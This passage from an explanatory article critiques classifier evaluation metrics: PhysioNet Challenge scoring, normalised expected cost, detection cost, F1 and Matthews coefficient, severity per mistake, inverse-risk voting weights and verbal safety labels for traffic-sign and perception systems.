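| 90% | −0.30 |

When 90% of the recordings are normal, always answering "normal" is hard to outscore, and the program loses more credit for false alarms than it gains for correct detections. The share of normal recordings varies about as much between the real databases as between the upper rows of the table. According to the counts published by Perez Alday and colleagues, 48% of the training recordings but only 17% of the validation recordings are labeled as normal rhythm.

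This makes a drop in score from one hospital to another difficult to interpret. Perez Alday and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 47% between hidden recordings from China and those from the US state of Georgia, and by another 57% at an American institution whose data no team had seen. They suggest that the teams had fitted their programs too closely to the Chinese data. That may well be the main reason, but a different share of healthy patients would also change the scores.

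Reyna and colleagues report a drop of roughly 10% on hidden data, which may mean about 0.1 on the scoring scale. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* reports that the team in twelfth place scored 0.426 on the validation data and 0.298 on the full test set, a fall of 0.13, or 30%.

### Can random answers beat the baseline?

Some participants in the Challenge's online forum questioned the zero point. Wen Hao gave an example in which random answers scored higher than always answering "normal". Matt, replying for the organisers, accepted that this can happen, because a random answer sometimes gets partial credit for naming a similar heart problem. He argued that naming a similar problem is better than missing a problem, and that beating the baseline doesn't make a program acceptable. The random program would still have ranked low in the official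 results.

Another participant, Petr, pointed out that the formula breaks down if none of the recordings has an abnormality, because the perfect program and the baseline are then the same and the denominator is zero. In the same exchange, Matt said that random classifiers tend to get negative scores, which the organisers wanted to be possible, and that the choice of normalisation doesn't affect the ranking. He is right for any single test set, where every program has the same two constants, but the choice may affect the ranking when scores are averaged across several hospitals, each with its own constants.

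Whether reporting every diagnosis for everyone does better than always answering "normal" depends on the share of patients who are healthy. A program that reports every diagnosis gets about 0.39 per recording, whether the patient is healthy or has atrial fibrillation. If half of the patients are healthy, always answering "normal" gets 0.55, so the program that reports everything has a negative score (−0.36). If only 17% are healthy, always answering "normal" gets 0.25, and the program that reports everything scores +0.18, even though it ignores the recordings. The two strategies do equally well when about a third of the patients are healthy.

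The weights are also open to dispute. When the PhysioNet Challenge organisers announced the scoring function in *New Challenge scoring function* (2020), they said they didn't claim the exact weights were optimal. *MedTric*, which proposes another measure for diagnostic programs, notes that the Challenge's measure is limited to the Challenge's own data unless someone supplies the medical knowledge to adapt it.

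### Dividing by the best fixed answer

Ferrer proposes a different baseline for expected cost, which avoids this problem. The normalised expected cost is the classifier's cost divided by that of the best fixed answer:

$$NEC = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}\,P_i\,q_{ij}}{\min_j \sum_i c_{ij}\,P_i}$$

The denominator is the lowest cost possible without looking at the input, which is the cost of always giving the best fixed answer. A score of 0 means that the classifier made no costly errors, 1 means that it did no better than that fixed answer, and anything above 1 means that it did worse. Random answers can't be expected to score below 1, because their expected cost is an average of the costs of the fixed answers, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

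The Challenge's score has almost the same structure. It is 1 minus the ratio of the credit a program loses to the credit lost by always answering "normal", with both losses measured against a perfect program. The difference is that "normal" isn't always the best fixed answer, so programs that ignore the recording can score above 0.

For the toy test set of Stop signs, 30s and 80s, we need weights for the confusions that the toy classifier never made. Suppose that reading a Stop sign as a 30 has a weight of 10, and that reading either speed limit as a Stop sign has a weight of 1. The fixed answers then have these costs:

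| Fixed answer | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| Always Stop | 0.40 × 1 + 0.50 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Always 30 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.50 × 1 | 1.5 |
| Always 80 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.40 × 10 | 5.0 |

The first toy classifier has an R of 0.07, so its normalised cost is 0.07/0.9, or about 0.08. This means it leaves about 8% of the harm that would remain if the car treated every sign as a Stop sign. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply both R and the 0.9 baseline by ten, so the normalised cost doesn't depend on the units of the weights.

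Normalising does not remove the influence of the class mix. In the town centre from the earlier example, with 30% Stop signs, 60% 30s and 10% 80s, the same classifier has an R of 0.122 and the best fixed answer has a cost of 0.7. The normalised cost rises to 0.17, although the classifier is no worse at reading any sign. To compare datasets, Ferrer recommends choosing one set of costs and one class mix, and applying both to the error rates from each dataset. Any remaining difference then comes from the error rates, for example because one dataset has blurrier pictures.

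Risk scores can be compared across test sets only if the test sets have the same classes. The German and Arabic benchmarks don't, so the normalised cost could show how much VGG16 improves on always giving the same answer in each country, but not in which country it is safer.

### The detection cost for recognising speakers

The speech researchers who take part in NIST's evaluations have long measured systems by expected cost. In speaker verification, a system decides whether a recording comes from a particular person. It can miss a true match or raise a false alarm, and the cost of the two errors together is commonly known as the detection cost. In its normalised form, using Ferrer's formula for two classes, it is

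$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}\,P\,q_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-P)\,q_{\text{fa}}}{\min\big(C_{\text{miss}}\,P,\; C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-P)\big)}$$

where $P$ is the share of true matches, $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{fa}}$ are the costs of the two errors, and $q_{\text{miss}}$ and $q_{\text{fa}}$ are their rates.

For example, suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and only 1% of the recordings are true matches. Rejecting every recording would cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per recording. A system that misses 5% of the matches and raises false alarms on 2% of the other recordings costs 0.005 + 0.0198 = 0.0248 per recording. Dividing by 0.1 gives a normalised cost of 0.25. If it raised false alarms on 15% instead, the normalised cost would be 1.5, so it would do worse than rejecting every recording, even though it would classify 95% of the matches and 85% of the other recordings correctly.

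Ferrer also shows that only the ratio of $C_{\text{miss}}P$ to $C_{\text{fa}}(1-P)$ matters. A cost ratio of 10 with 1% true matches gives the same measure as equal costs with about 9% true matches. Stated costs alone therefore don't show whether two evaluations use the same measure, because the measure also depends on $P$.

### Why not use a standard measure instead?

Anyone who would rather not choose costs can use a single-number metric already common in machine learning, though Lombardo and colleagues note no consensus on which should be the standard. In *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, Ferrer (2025) argues that expected cost is better than two popular candidates, the F-score and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

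The F-score combines precision and recall. In its usual form, F1, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correctly detected cases. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the true classes and the answers. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth.

Ferrer's 2022 paper compares several systems on a balanced test set of 1,000 items. In medical terms, 500 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and three of the systems make 250 errors each:

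| Missed tumours | False alarms | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the systems are equally good. F1 is highest for the system that reports the most tumours. The Matthews coefficient is higher for the two lopsided systems than for the balanced one, even though half of the patients have a tumour. Ferrer traces both effects to the formulas, which scale an expected cost by a factor that depends on how often the system gives each answer.

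If a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, it is more direct to give misses a larger penalty than to rely on F1, though a doctor may agree with F1 in ranking the system that misses no tumours first. Counting each miss double would give the three systems 250, 375 and 500 points, and the reason for the differences would be clear. The F-score's beta parameter shifts its emphasis towards misses, but the score still depends on how many tumours the system reports.

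F1 can also make a system look useful when it isn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and a system misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.64, while the best fixed answer, "tumour" for everyone, gets only 0.18. But if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the system is no better than sending everyone home, which also makes 100 errors. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the system has a normalised cost of 0.55 and is worth having. Whether the system helps depends on these costs, but its F1 is 0.64 in both cases.

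Neither measure can include a severity matrix, so for 43 sign classes, neither can distinguish a Stop sign misread as an 80 speed limit sign from one warning sign misread as another.

### Severity per mistake

Another tempting figure is the average severity of a mistake, which is the total number of weighted points divided by the number of errors instead of the number of images. It appears to answer a sensible question, namely how bad this network's mistakes are when it makes one. For the German signs, the results are:

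| System | Weighted points | All errors | Points per mistake | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 605 | 368 | 1.64 | 0.096 |
| VGG16 | 262 | 166 | 1.58 | 0.041 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 197 | 118 | 1.67 | 0.031 |
| Weighted soft voting | 134 | 101 | 1.33 | 0.021 |

By this measure AlexNet is slightly better than EfficientNetB0, although it makes more severe errors, more minor errors and more errors at level 0.

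An extra error lowers the average whenever its weight is below the current average. If EfficientNetB0 made 50 more level 0 errors on warning signs, its average would fall from 1.67 to 1.17, and it would look safer. If its developers instead corrected all 74 of its level 0 errors, the average would rise to 4.48, and the network would look almost three times as risky even though it had become more accurate.

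The average severity of a mistake can fall while R rises. On the clean images of the second split, EfficientNetB0's mistakes averaged 1.59 points. Under the stronger attack at its smaller size, the average fell to 0.95 because the attack produced many mild errors, but R rose to 14 times its clean value. A team that tracked only severity per mistake would conclude that the attack had made the network safer.

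The figure is still useful next to the error rate, because R is the product of the two:

$$R = \text{error rate} \times \text{average severity per mistake}$$

The error rate times the average severity of a mistake is 0.0583 × 1.64 for AlexNet and 0.0187 × 1.67 for EfficientNetB0. AlexNet's higher risk comes entirely from making more mistakes, so its developers would gain most from improving its overall accuracy. Weighted soft voting makes fewer and milder mistakes than EfficientNetB0, and its lower risk comes mostly from the milder mistakes.

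### Turning risk scores into votes

Gao and colleagues' voting weights also compare networks by R. Each network's share of the vote is

$$w_i = \frac{1/R_i}{\sum_j 1/R_j}$$

The shares were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0 on the half of the German test images set aside for this purpose. Multiplying every severity weight by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so this use of R doesn't depend on the unit.

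EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total voting weight, so it alone decides any vote in which each network names one sign, but that majority depends heavily on the test images. If Gao and colleagues had swapped the two halves of the test set, the shares would have been about 0.157, 0.362 and 0.481, and AlexNet and VGG16 could have outvoted EfficientNetB0 whenever they agreed. On the half they did use, five additional severe errors by EfficientNetB0 would have removed its majority.

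The formula also fails for a network with no weighted errors, the best possible result, because its R is 0 and dividing by zero leaves its share undefined. Very low error counts cause problems too. Suppose three networks make one, two and three minor errors on thousands of images, and no severe ones. Their shares are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, so the first decides every such vote because it made one minor error fewer than the second. This is a realistic danger on the Arabic signs, where VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 made only 19 minor errors each and no severe ones.

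Adding a small constant $c$ to every risk score, so that the shares are proportional to $1/(R_i + c)$, prevents division by zero and limits the effect of small differences between scores. With a $c$ of 0.02, EfficientNetB0's share on the German signs falls to about 0.49. With a $c$ of 1, the shares are proportional to the safety scores and are nearly equal, at 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34. The constant has to suit the scale of the severity weights, which brings back the problem of units.

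Soft voting is less sensitive to all of this, because a network with a share of 0.573 can still be outvoted when its confidence in its answer is low.

### Attaching words to the numbers

A safety score between 0 and 1 has no obvious meaning, so some researchers add verbal labels. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, propose a score for systems that detect and track objects around a car, and divide it into five bands:

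| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | insufficient, high risk of fatality |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | bad, existing risk for serious violation |
| above 0.4 to 0.6 | good, low probability of minor injuries |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | very good, low risk of collisions with only material damage |
| above 0.8 to 1.0 | excellent, high probability of safe status |

The score starts from how completely and precisely the system detects objects, then falls if it detects them late or misses one that the car might hit. Missing such an object multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 if it would risk serious injuries and 0 if it would probably kill someone. The original term for injury seems to be "violation".

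Volk and colleagues chose the two middle factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels, and kept them lenient enough that the final score wouldn't drop too fast. These are reasonable ways to design a scale, but they don't make the score a probability of injury.

A low score can also get an injury label when it has another cause. For one system on a simulated motorway, the two measures of detection quality were 0.05 and 0.39. Their average, 0.22, would fall in the band for a risk of serious injury even before any deduction for a possible collision. The final score was 0.13, or "high risk of fatality". The YOLOv3 network scored 0.20 at a simulated crossing, also "high risk of fatality", but a score of 0.21 would have put it in the next band up.

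Applying these labels to the traffic sign scores would be worse. All nine of Gao and colleagues' systems would be rated "excellent" on clean images. Under the stronger attack, EfficientNetB0 would be rated "very good", with a safety score of 70.23%, although it misclassified 45% of the signs. The imaginary classifier that classifies every sign in the German extract as "Danger" would also be rated "very good". Multiplying the severity weights by ten would lower AlexNet's rating from "excellent" to "good" without changing any of its predictions.

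To justify a label such as "low probability of minor injuries", a team would first have to define it, for example as less than one injury in 1,000 drives of a certain kind. It would then run many drives, first in a simulator, with systems from every band and count the injuries. By the rule of three, showing that a band meets this definition would take about 3,000 independent drives without an injury. The bands would also have to stay in the same order of injury risk on roads and systems that the team hadn't used to draw the boundaries.

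Volk and colleagues compared their score with other measures of detection on recorded and simulated scenes, but not with injuries. They state that the score doesn't guarantee a car's safety, since it leaves out how the car predicts other people's movements and plans its own. Until someone counts the injuries in each score band, a plain description of the errors, such as "misses one in five pedestrians within braking distance", would give a reader more information than "high risk of fatality".
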